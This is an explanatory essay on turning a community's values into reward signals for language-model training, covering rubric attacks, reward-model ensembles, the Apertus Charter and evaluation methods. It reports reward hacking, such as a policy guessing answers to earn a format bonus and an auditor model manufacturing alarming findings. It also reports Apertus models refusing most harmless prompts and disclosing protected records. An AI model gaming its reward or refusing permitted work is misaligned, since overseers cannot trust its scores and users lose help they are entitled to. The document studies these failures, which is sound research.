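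The attacker, the judge of faults and the reviewer all use the same underlying model, so the process won't find anything that model doesn't classify as a fault. This is a serious weakness when the reward is meant to capture values. Members of a community could do the attacking themselves by competing to write the worst reply to the father's family that still passes their rubric. For example, a reply that avoids falsehoods, warns about fresh grief and offers a gentle sentence to say would get full marks from the rubric shown earlier, even if it also suggested visiting less often so that the father asks less.

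Policies also exploit points they can earn without doing the task. In the web-search stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues at first gave a bonus for putting an answer in the required format. The policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. The father's rubric has a similar flaw, since a blank answer earns 7/12. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) further reduces opportunities for reward hacking by scoring criteria with programs where possible and showing the judge only the context it needs.

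### Rewriting criteria during training

Attacking a reward before training reveals only the faults that the attacker thinks of, whereas a policy keeps producing new ones. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write cited reports, and updated the scoring rubrics at every training step. A language model read the policy's answers to a prompt and proposed criteria for strengths and faults that the existing rubric missed. For example, if the policy began copying sources word for word to raise its citation score, the language model could propose a criterion against copying. The initial criteria stayed throughout training, and the software kept the new criteria whose scores varied most between answers.

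Without the new criteria, average performance was up to two points lower, and the gap widened during training. The method also works without a strong proprietary judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, wrote and checked the criteria, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared to 59.6 with OpenAI's models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The full final training run, including the rubrics, took 27,000 GPU-hours, or about $54,000 at the roughly $2 per GPU-hour implied by Olmo 3's costs.

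Keeping the criteria that separate answers most could backfire. *Rubric Dropout* tested a related method that gives such criteria more weight, and its medical score late in training was 27.0, below the unmodified run's 28.2. Answers may differ most on the criteria that the policy is currently learning to exploit. DR Tulu may have avoided this problem because it also kept adding criteria against new exploits.

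*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises existing criteria because judges can give credit for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82% of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 70%.

One method has the judge give each criterion three marks: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is support for it. Only the lowest mark counts. Between stages of training, a model proposes clearer wording for the criteria, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The new wording is adopted only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged. The method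 also gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing major ones.

The table shows accuracy scores on the hardest HealthBench questions. Dr. GRPO keeps the original rubric but changes the update, which no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation or adjusts for answer length.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
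|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

A small change to the update achieved most of what the elaborate method did. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B with the finished rubric from the start, it scored 9.0, lower than with the original rubric. They suggest that the criteria help most when they match the policy's current errors, but they ran each setting only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

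When a language model adds criteria to a charter's rubric during training, members have not voted on those additions, even if they voted on the original rubric. The acceptance test in *MetaRubric* partly addresses this problem, because members could serve as the reference panel.

### Averaging several scorers

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging reward models reduces hacking. It proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from training carry over to the true reward. Averaging can bring the proxy closer to the true reward because, if four scorers make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is about half as large.

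Averaging scores does not remove errors that the scorers share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four small models from different developers as the reward. The averaged reward was smoother than a single model's, but accuracy still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Stronger judges might delay this, but using models from several developers did not prevent it here.

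A policy can also exploit just one scorer in the group. If one of four scorers adds 8 points for a particular phrase, the average rises by 2. Using the lowest score instead would block that exploit, but the harshest scorer would then determine the reward.

Every extra scorer also adds computation for every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation, such as having reward models share one network with separate final layers, or merging the parameters of several reward models into one. Models that share most of their parameters probably share many biases. Mixing model families has a different problem, because averaging a Gemma-based model that favours love with a Llama-based model that favours freedom still doesn't produce a value the community chose.

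### Retraining a reward model on its mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own errors. As a policy trained to write good answers generates text, REFORM chooses each token from the policy's most likely options, favouring those that lower the reward model's score. This should produce a good answer that the reward model scores too low. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model scores too high. REFORM keeps the answers that reverse the original ranking, adds them to the training data with the intended labels, and retrains the reward model.

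The researchers searched for mistakes around only 5% of the original pairs, and the new pairs enlarged the training set by a tenth. To test the result, they padded answers, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or put them in capitals. They report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although capital letters were an exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs.

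Policies trained against the repaired reward model wrote about as well as before and were somewhat less harmful by Gemini's ratings. But Pathmanathan and Huang say the method can't find every error and doesn't explain the ones it finds.

The method also relies on automatic labels, assuming that a policy trained to write good answers still writes good ones when the software steers it toward low scores. That assumption is fairly safe when the labels concern whether an answer helps someone commit a crime. But advice about the father might really be worse when steered this way, and REFORM would then train the reward model to reward it. Members could check the new pairs first. For a set the size of the smaller one in the study, checking about 4,250 pairs would cost roughly $400 to $3,000 at the rates Skywork paid its annotators.

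### Comparing answers and adding calibration cases

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the judge compares. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models by questioning them to uncover unwanted behaviour that the researchers had planted through hidden instructions.

The researchers first scored each investigation on its own. One reward measured how concerning the results looked, and the other gave a pass or fail grade on models with planted behaviour. The policy learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established in the conversation. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also filled half of each training batch with calibration cases, in which the audited model had nothing planted.

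The resulting auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism score of its conversations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target realism separately. Comparisons made the reward harder to exploit, but Rosu and Wang found that the calibration cases were needed to keep false alarms rare.

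Auditing is easier to score than advice because the researchers know which models have something planted, while nobody knows the right reply to the father's family. The calibration cases probably carry over better than the comparisons, since they can use prompts with fairly clear right answers. A community that rewards kindness could add questions about train timetables and tax forms, and mark down answers that offer unneeded comfort. If it rewards honesty, it could add requests for fairy tales and mark down answers that object to invented events.

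Once every answer in a group shares a habit, such as ending by wishing the family peace, comparing the answers does not train the policy to drop it.

### Limiting the effect of each score

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and limit how far training moves the policy from its starting model. In Rufus-Air's web-search stage, Chang and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. The randomness of the policy's token choices (its entropy) rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty, but only to 0.94 with it, while held-out performance also improved. The penalty mainly requires running a frozen copy of the starting model. However, it resists good changes as well as bad ones, and it may not prevent an exploit that needs only a small change from the starting model. In the experiment on faithful answers, a KL penalty limited copying, but the policy refused more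 questions.

Stopping training early saves computation, and in the science runs above it would have helped more than dropout did. It is hard to know when to stop, but the self-internalization gap is one signal that takes little compute. Running the stage with the most exploitable reward last, as Rufus-Air did, shortens the policy's exposure to that reward.

A third option is to subtract the group's mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers get the same score and one does better, dividing gives the better answer the same advantage whether its lead is small or large. Without the division, its advantage is proportional to its lead.

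| Lead of the best answer | Its advantage with division | Its advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3.75 | +0.94 |
| 0.1 | +3.75 | +0.09 |

When the policy update divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a reward lead of 0.1 pushes the policy as hard as a lead of 1.0. In the search stage, a lead of 0.1 could come from partial credit that the judge might not award a second time. Groups with such small leads were common because the team had kept questions that the policy solved in only one to three of eight attempts.

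In the comparison by Chang and colleagues mentioned earlier, the run without division stayed ahead throughout. The comparison covered only one pair of runs, and the judge could check responses against correct answers. Judgements about values are likely to be noisier, so the argument for leaving out the division should be at least as strong for them.

The change adds no overhead, but it doesn't correct a biased judge. With it, a small bonus for wishing the family peace would push the policy about a fortieth as hard in a group where nothing else differed, though still in the same direction every time.

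### A judge that training never uses

The training reward can't show whether any of these methods worked. In the medical runs in *Rubric Dropout*, the average training reward late in the run was slightly higher with no criteria hidden (98.0) than with half of them hidden (97.6), but Claude gave the policy trained with half hidden a higher score. Fan and Yoon saw a similar disagreement under ordinary training, where the reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave lower scores.

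The outside judge can also be biased. If it scores every answer two points too low, its scores will still show when the policy stops improving. A bias it shares with the training judge is more dangerous. For example, if both judges favor answers that end with a wish for peace, both scores will rise as more answers end that way, and this will look like real improvement.

The evaluator should come from a different model family than the training judge and use a different prompt. It should also judge some answers without the training rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a very accurate judge can't use a rubric to detect faults the rubric leaves out. Testing on new prompts is not enough by itself. The Rufus-Air team tracked the Skywork score on held-out prompts, which can reveal memorised answers but not a habit that Skywork overrates on all prompts.

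Where questions with fixed answers exist, using them avoids reward hacking altogether. On PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe labels, *MetaRubric* beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points but Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8. A community's calibration cases could play a similar role to fixed answers.

An evaluator's scores also become less reliable the more a group uses them to choose between models. If the group compares 30 saved versions of a policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, it is selecting partly for the evaluator's mistakes, as best-of-N selection does. The group needs a final check that it did not use to make those choices, such as members reading answers without knowing which model wrote them.

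### What a small group could run

A separate evaluator is affordable because it needs to score only a sample of the answers. Scoring 200 answers every 20 steps over 600 steps takes 6,000 judgements. At 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens each, these would cost about $54 in total at the prices *Rubric Dropout* lists for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A group should set up the evaluator before trying the other methods, because without it the group can't compare them or tell when to stop training.

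Leaving out the division by the standard deviation takes no extra resources, and neither does dropout for a group with long rubrics. Attacking the rubric by hand takes a few evenings of members' time, and the automated version worked with 2,000 prompts and eight GPUs for training. Calibration prompts are easy to write and mostly easy to score. A group with its own reward model could also use REFORM if members check the new pairs. REFORM requires training two more policies and a second round of reward-model training.

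Rewriting criteria at every step is possible with an open eight-billion-parameter judge, but it takes more engineering, and members would have to keep reviewing the criteria the model adds. Large ensembles are harder to justify. For most small groups, a second judge will be more useful if its scores are kept out of the reward, so the policy can't learn to exploit them.

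## Turning a community's principles into a reward

A group that has only a list of principles needs a way to turn them into scores for millions of answers. Apertus is the best-documented attempt. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built it and published the principles, the judge's prompt and the training formula.

Anthropic introduced the general approach, constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a model criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of them. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human choices about harmlessness in training a reward model. The Apertus team also had people write the principles and a model apply them, but it wrote different principles and used a different training algorithm.

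### The Charter and the residents who rated it

The developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter themselves, drawing on values they associate with Switzerland's constitution, such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. The charter has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. Under Article 10, for example, people must keep ultimate control, the AI must not pursue interests of its own, and its answers should support people in making their own decisions.

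Hernández-Cano and colleagues then surveyed 163 Swiss residents and analysed the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Each person read every article and said how consistently chatbots should follow it. The table gives the percentages for six of the articles.

| Article | Definitely | Probably | Neutral or unsure | Probably or definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 91.3 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
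| Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Resolving value conflicts | 67.6 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Professional competence boundaries | 61.8 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Collective decision-making | 61.0 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Long-term orientation | 59.5 | 26.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

The team reports average agreement of 97.3%, which leaves out the neutral answers. With those included, about 91% of answers were favourable. (The paper's own figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%, so the headline number also seems slightly too high.)

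This high agreement doesn't show that the Charter is distinctively Swiss, because most people anywhere would probably endorse courtesy and verified facts. Respondents also didn't judge any answers in the survey, so two residents who chose "definitely" for every article could still disagree about what to tell the widowed father.

Article 5, on value conflicts, is the obvious one to consult in his case. It requires the AI to handle trade-offs openly while preserving its principles, but it doesn't specify which value should win. The AI could meet that requirement by advising either talking about the wedding or telling him the truth each time, as long as it acknowledged what that choice gave up. When the residents ranked the articles by importance, they put the one on knowledge and reasoning first and Article 5 in the bottom three, along with those on long-term orientation and collective decision-making.

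### Which prompts the Charter covers

The team applied the Charter only to prompts it classed as controversial, meaning ones where a good answer depends on the respondent's values. Qwen3-32B rated each prompt from 0 to 3. In its instructions, a multiplication problem is a 0, a question about what makes a good workplace leader is a 2, and a question about whether parents may withdraw children from certain lessons is a 3.

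The classifier matched 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the team's own institutions. The task was also hard for the volunteers, who were unanimous on only 52% of the items and agreed in pairs 66% of the time. Another Qwen model scored between 59% and 72%, depending on which of four prompts it received. The team chose the best combination of model and prompt using the same labels, so 73% is probably a slight overestimate.

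The team added prompts from a collection of toxic conversations and from PRISM, a dataset about people's values, which brought the totals to 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others. The Charter judge scored answers to only the controversial prompts, 16% of the total, and a Skywork reward model scored answers to the rest. One published example of a controversial prompt is a request to flood forums with false health claims about vaccines. Few people would disagree about how to answer that, so the category includes plain misuse as well as real disputes.

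The classifier could put the question about the father in either group. Its instructions mention conflicts between duties and consequences, but most of the examples concern public policy. If it labeled the question ordinary, Skywork would score the answers, and the Charter would have no direct effect on their reward.

### How the judge scored an answer

Five open-weight models, two Llama and three Qwen, generated candidate answers. For the controversial prompts, the team had them answer either as varied personas from a collection of 200,000 or as a persona based on the Charter. Apertus generated ten more answers to each prompt. It had already been trained to imitate about four million sample answers, including 226 to questions about the Charter.

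Qwen3-32B then acted as the judge. It received the whole Charter, the prompt and one answer, and returned a number from 1 to 9 without any reasoning or explanation. The final score was the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. In the team's tests, comparing answers in pairs worked slightly better but took more calls to the judge, so the team scored each answer alone and compared only the top five in pairs. For 16 answers, that would take 26 calls instead of 120 if the judge sees each pair once.

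The Charter's clauses are numbered so that a judge can refer to them, but this judge gave no reasons. A community could run the judge again on a sample and ask for explanations, but those explanations may not match the reasons for the original scores.

### From scores to ranks

Apertus 1.0 was trained with Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which replaces each answer's score with its rank against a set of reference answers, here the ten answers from Apertus. An answer's quantile reward is the share of reference answers whose scores it equals or beats. If the judge gives an answer 6.8 and eight of the ten reference answers got 6.8 or less, its quantile reward is 0.8.

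Skywork's scores have no fixed zero and can be negative, while the Charter judge's scores run from 1 to 9. Converting both to ranks gives numbers between 0 and 1 that the same training run can use.

The loss for one answer is

loss = (quantile reward − β × ln Z − β × ln(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability))²

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty and

Z = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

DPO needs pairs of answers so that a constant in its formula, Z, cancels out. QRPO can compute Z because it uses ranks, and the ranks of the starting model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever scorer is used. QRPO can therefore train on answers one at a time.

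The loss is zero when the policy's probability for the answer has changed by exactly the amount the quantile reward calls for. The team set β to 5 divided by the answer's length in tokens, which averaged about 0.03. At that value, which corresponds to an answer of about 167 tokens, the formula gives these targets:

| Quantile reward | Target probability of the whole answer, relative to the start | Average change per token |
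|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 times as likely | +2.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times as likely | +0.1% |
| 0.8 | One twenty-fourth as likely | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | About one five-hundred-thousandth as likely | −7.6% |

The break-even point is about 0.89, so an answer that equals or beats eight of the ten references (0.8) still has a target below its starting probability. The numbers for whole answers look extreme because small changes to each token's probability multiply over a long answer. A short training run with a low learning rate will move the policy only part of the way to the target.

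The team rarely used answers with middling scores. For ordinary prompts, they trained on one answer that scored above all ten references and one that scored below the references' 20th percentile. Early experiments had shown only a slight advantage from using these extremes.

Ranking discards how far one answer outscores another, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. An answer that barely outscores all ten references gets the same quantile reward of 1 as a far better one.

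QRPO is used offline here, meaning that all the answers were written and scored before training began. This limits reward hacking considerably, because the policy cannot generate new phrases and be rewarded for the ones the judge overrates. It can still learn a bias already present in the stored answers, such as a preference for replies that end by wishing the family peace. As with DPO on a fixed dataset, the policy also gets no feedback on new faults it develops during training.

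### A judge tested on damaged answers

To check the judge, the team had a language model add obvious faults to a good answer, one at a time. These included wrong facts, contradictions, missing sections, typing errors and ignored instructions. The team then compared the judge's scores with the correct ranking, in which versions with fewer added faults ranked higher.

This tests whether the judge detects bad writing and reasoning. The instructions for damaging the answers required them to be objectively worse in quality, not just different in content, which excludes most disagreements about values. Almost any competent judge would mark down an answer with false dates and broken sentences, with or without the Charter in its prompt.

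A better test would compare two equally well-written replies that differ on the value, such as one that leaves the decision about the father to his family and one that makes it for them. The team could also run the judge without the Charter, or with one that has different priorities. If the ranking of answers hardly changed, the judge would be applying its own standards.

Qwen3-32B also damaged the answers and wrote some of the candidates. Judges can favour answers from their own model family, and this design lets that bias affect training directly. The references all came from Apertus, while three of the five outside models that wrote answers were Qwen models. A small bonus for Qwen's style would therefore lift Qwen's answers above the references, and Apertus would learn to produce them.

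None of the benchmarks for Apertus 1.0 measured how well the models followed the Charter. They covered knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction following, culture and safety. SwitzerlandQA, for example, tests factual knowledge, such as the name of the country's highest mountain, with more than 9,000 questions in each of five languages. The first release showed that a public institution can run such a process on 70-billion-parameter models, but it did not show whether the Charter had changed how the models behave.

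### Feedback in place of a score

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. By then, its developers had renamed their principles the Apertus Charter (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The new version does have a charter benchmark, and the developers replaced both halves of the earlier method.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) now uses DPO for general quality, partly in an online form. During training, the eight-billion-parameter policy writes 12 answers to each prompt. Qwen3.6-27B scores them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair. This gives the policy feedback on its current behaviour, but it also removes a protection of offline training, because the policy can now learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. The 70-billion-parameter model first needed a round of offline DPO, because online training alone made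 its answers short and brittle.

The Charter gets its own final stage, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses no numerical score at all:

1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A judge reads the answer alongside the Charter and writes advice on how to follow the Charter more closely.
3. The software adds this advice to the prompt and computes how likely the same model would now be to write each token of its original answer.
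4. Training moves the model toward those probabilities when it sees the prompt alone.

Suppose the policy tells the father's family that they "must" correct him, and it gave that word a probability of 0.3. The judge advises leaving the choice to the family. When the model is given this advice, it assigns "must" a probability of only 0.05, so training lowers the word's probability even when the advice is absent. This method can change one word and leave the rest alone, whereas a single score would have pushed every token of the answer in the same direction. It also produces written reasons that members of a community could read, although those reasons still come from a judge interpreting the Charter.

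The stage used only 8,354 prompts and two hours on 128 GPUs, which would cost about $500 at $2 per GPU-hour. All the prompts came from a safety dataset, which worked better in the team's comparison than general instructions or PRISM. A model trained this way therefore gets much more practice at declining dangerous requests than at advising a family in distress.

### How much the charter stage added

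*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gives the charter scores that the developers reported for each stage of the smaller model.

| Apertus 1.5 8B after | Charter score |
|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers | 33 |
| Training on verifiable rewards | 34 |
| DPO for general quality | 57 |
| SDPO with the Charter | 67 |

More than two thirds of the improvement after the second stage came from training for general quality. The larger model scored 72, and its released version never went through the charter stage. Xu and colleagues had dropped that stage because it seemed to hurt performance in mathematics, but they later traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings. After they fixed the settings, the stage raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4 points.

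Either the Charter mostly describes what any good chatbot does, or the benchmark rewards general polish. The survey results suggest the first, since the articles residents valued most could belong to any company's guidelines. The second has some support too, because the charter stage also raised the smaller model's score on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, by 10 points. The team used the charter score, among other benchmarks, to guide its choices during development, which tends to make the final figures somewhat favourable.

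One of those choices shows how developers set priorities that a charter leaves open. When the policy criticised its own answers, it won 73.2% of charter comparisons, against 67.4% with Qwen as the critic. But self-criticism lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team used Qwen. That may well be the right decision for a general-purpose model, but the surveyed residents had no say in how much weight the Charter received.

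Refusals also rose. Otroshi Shahreza cites figures from the developers' report that the smaller model now refuses 81.5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the larger model 67.6%. The charter stage can't have caused the larger model's refusals, so training for general quality must account for much of the problem. A needless refusal satisfies the article on preventing harm but fails the one on useful answers.

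Otroshi Shahreza's own experiments tested privacy, which the Charter covers in Article 8. He gave the models invented personal records and a rule against disclosing them to other people. An ordinary user then gave a wrong social security number or diagnosis for someone else and asked for a correction. The two Apertus models disclosed protected information in 96% and 95% of these requests, while Gemma 4 31B never did. This test covers only a narrow part of privacy. But the larger Apertus model had the higher charter score and still failed almost every time, so the score is a poor guide to how a model behaves when one of the values is tested directly.

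### One judge or several

In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a presentation given before the new release, project co-lead Schlag says that a diverse set of open-weight models judges Apertus by the Charter, without direct human feedback. The published methods used a narrower set of judges, all from the Qwen family, and each stage relied on one judge at a time. Apertus 1.0 used Qwen3-32B as its charter judge, and version 1.5 used Qwen3.6-27B. For general quality, version 1.5 used that same model and a larger Qwen model.

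More judges might not have helped much with values. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared groups of up to five LLM judges with human raters. On a rubric about task quality, two judges together came closer to the average human score than a single human rater did. On two subjective rubrics, no group came as close as a single rater, and by the paper's extrapolation, even a very large group would fall short.

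### Letting other people choose the values

In Apertus, the developers chose the principles and a sample of residents approved them. Other projects involve more people earlier, or collect people's choices instead of principles. The main examples are Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project; PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of human preferences; and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

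| Project | Who supplied the values | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Developers, with 163 residents rating the result | Yes, in two sizes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | Yes, a small research model |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | No, the project published data |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Only in experiments |
| Community Notes | Volunteers who rate notes | Proposed in 2025 |

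Collective Constitutional AI began in 2023. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to write 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

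This is the clearest case of a model trained on a public's own principles. Participants could propose new ideas, which the Swiss residents could not. But the organisers left out statements that divided the two main groups of voters. That rule is sensible for a document meant to represent everyone, but it removes the questions on which a model would need guidance. For example, a statement that honesty matters would pass easily, while one that families should correct a confused parent every time would probably split the vote and be left out.

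### Learning from recorded preferences

PRISM contains people's conversations with 21 language models, their ratings of the answers, and information about each person's background. Many of the conversations concerned values or controversial subjects. A group can therefore select the raters it considers its own and train a reward model on their ratings, but it may find few of them. The dataset covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and the British and American samples are much larger than the rest.

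The Apertus team had this data but used only the prompts. The scores came from its judge, not from the ratings in which people had expressed their own values. Very few of the raters, if any, were Swiss, but their ratings would have given the team human choices to compare with the judge's.

Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta and their collaborators released in 2025, is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Its main lesson is that people need to choose from answers that reflect different values. In a preliminary study of 15,000 people, the researchers found that human preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If four models all advise the father's family to change the subject gently, the family's choices can't show that some members wanted candour. The researchers therefore prompted a model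 to write answers that deliberately differed in their values. The personas in the Apertus pipeline may have served a similar purpose, though a model chose between those answers.

In both datasets, people judge actual answers, so no one has to interpret a charter. But neither provides a public statement of principles that members can debate and amend. Both also define a community by nationality or some other recorded trait, and someone still has to decide what to do when its members disagree.

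### Rewarding agreement between camps

Community Notes handles disagreement differently. X shows a volunteer's note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The software estimates this by fitting a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term captures support that comes from shared opinions, so the helpfulness term reflects only support that doesn't depend on the rater's side.

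Suppose a community of 100 people, split into camps of 90 and 10, votes on two replies to the father's family. The camps have positions of +1 and −1. This example leaves out the first two terms and the penalties that the real system adds.

| Reply | Approval in the large camp | Approval in the small camp | Plain average | Helpfulness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
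| Second | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The formula rewards the second reply, while an average would reward the first. This gives it an advantage over both averaging and majority votes for a community that wants to protect its minorities.

Haiwen Li, Soham De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using such ratings to train models that write notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. The raters would supply the values, and people would still make the final decision on which notes appear. The paper argues for the approach and sets out research problems, but does not present a finished model. Because notes are short and mostly factual, it is unclear how well the method would work for personal advice, where a reply that offends neither camp might only tell the family to ask a doctor.

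### Groups with a language or a tradition of their own

Many language projects first aim to make a model competent in the language. The Apertus team made nearly 47,000 training examples for Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The examples teach translation, vocabulary and how to tell the varieties apart. They let Romansh speakers use the model in their own language, but they don't show which answers those speakers would prefer.

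Some religious services look up texts instead of training a reward. Magisterium AI, a Catholic service, answers from Church documents and cites them, and Fanar, an Arabic AI platform from Qatar, uses retrieval for questions about Islam. The values come from sources that believers already accept, though the developers choose which texts to include. This works best when a text addresses the question. In the father's case, a tradition may have many texts on both truthfulness and mercy, and the underlying model would still have to weigh them.

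A civic experiment came closer to that problem. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about three divisive prompts, including one about abortion, and ask what a wise answer would pay attention to. Other participants then judged whether one such consideration was wiser than another in that situation. The result is a map of which value should take priority in which circumstances, which neither the Swiss Charter nor a list of popular statements provides. For the father, it could record that honesty should come first until he can no longer remember being told, and comfort after that. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman did not train a model on the map.

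## Testing a community's reward signal, and what it costs

A group that uses a charter, a rubric or a set of comparisons to score answers needs to test whether the scores match its members' judgments. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 can't test this, because the group's members didn't decide which answers count as correct. The group should build its own test before training, while it can still change its plan if the result is bad.

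### Cases that members label

The basic test is a set of prompts with two answers each. Members choose the answer they would want the model to give, the reward scores both, and accuracy is how often the reward scores the members' choice higher. The group has to keep these cases out of the judge's prompt and the reward model's training data. Some of the answers should come from the policy the group plans to train, since a reward model that ranks collected answers well can still rank that policy's answers badly.

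Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, offer the best evidence on how to choose the cases and the people. Their dataset, Re3Culture, came out in October 2026 and holds judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A group could copy much of its design, although the study doesn't test rewards or finished models. Participants answered a question only if they had rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and real-life plausibility. Their choices differed by country. Singaporeans, for example, picked questions on religion about two percentage points more often than the four-country average.

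A survey of general values is a poor substitute for such cases. Yao and colleagues compared people's answers to a standard values questionnaire with the values they ranked highest in concrete situations. The answers predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated between the two sets of values, which probably lowered the figure somewhat. Even so, a resident's approval of a charter article is weak evidence of which answer that resident would choose for the widowed father.

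Choices between answers are also hard to interpret, because people choose for many reasons. The team examined the explanations that PRISM's raters gave in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the rater's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Some raters may have cared about values without saying so. But a reward could match many of these choices just by scoring helpful answers highly, so a group should ask members to name the value that decided each choice.

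A community also has to decide what to ask its members. Re3Culture recorded both what people personally valued and what they thought their community expected, and the two differed. Language models playing members of a culture gave answers closer to the perceived expectations, and they resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. A community that used simulated members to save money would therefore probably get a picture of its conventions more than of its members' personal values.

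### Pairs that differ in one value

Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once. A near-miss pair keeps the length, facts and tone the same and changes only the value at stake. Writing each answer in two tones as well shows how much the value counts compared with the style. Suppose a reward gives these scores to four replies about the father:

| | Warm tone | Curt tone |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about the wedding | 7.6 | 6.3 |
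| Tell him the truth each time | 7.2 | 5.9 |

If members prefer talking about the wedding, the reward passes both near-miss pairs by 0.4 points each. But a warm tone adds 1.3 points, so a warm reply with the advice members rejected scores higher than a curt reply with the advice they wanted. A policy trained on this reward can therefore raise its score more by changing its tone than by changing its advice.

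Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, built many pairs like these to test reward signals. They took 24 prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o write two replies to each, with opposite stances on a statement from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They then varied the replies' length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Four LLM judges and two Skywork reward models had to pick the reply a particular person would prefer. The person's profile contained about 200 statements of values, based on a real survey respondent, and four statements about style.

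With the full profile, the best scorer was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those statements. The drop still suggests that scorers have trouble finding the relevant statement in a long list, and a charter with dozens of clauses may cause the same problem. A group could try giving the judge only the articles relevant to a prompt, but someone would have to choose them.

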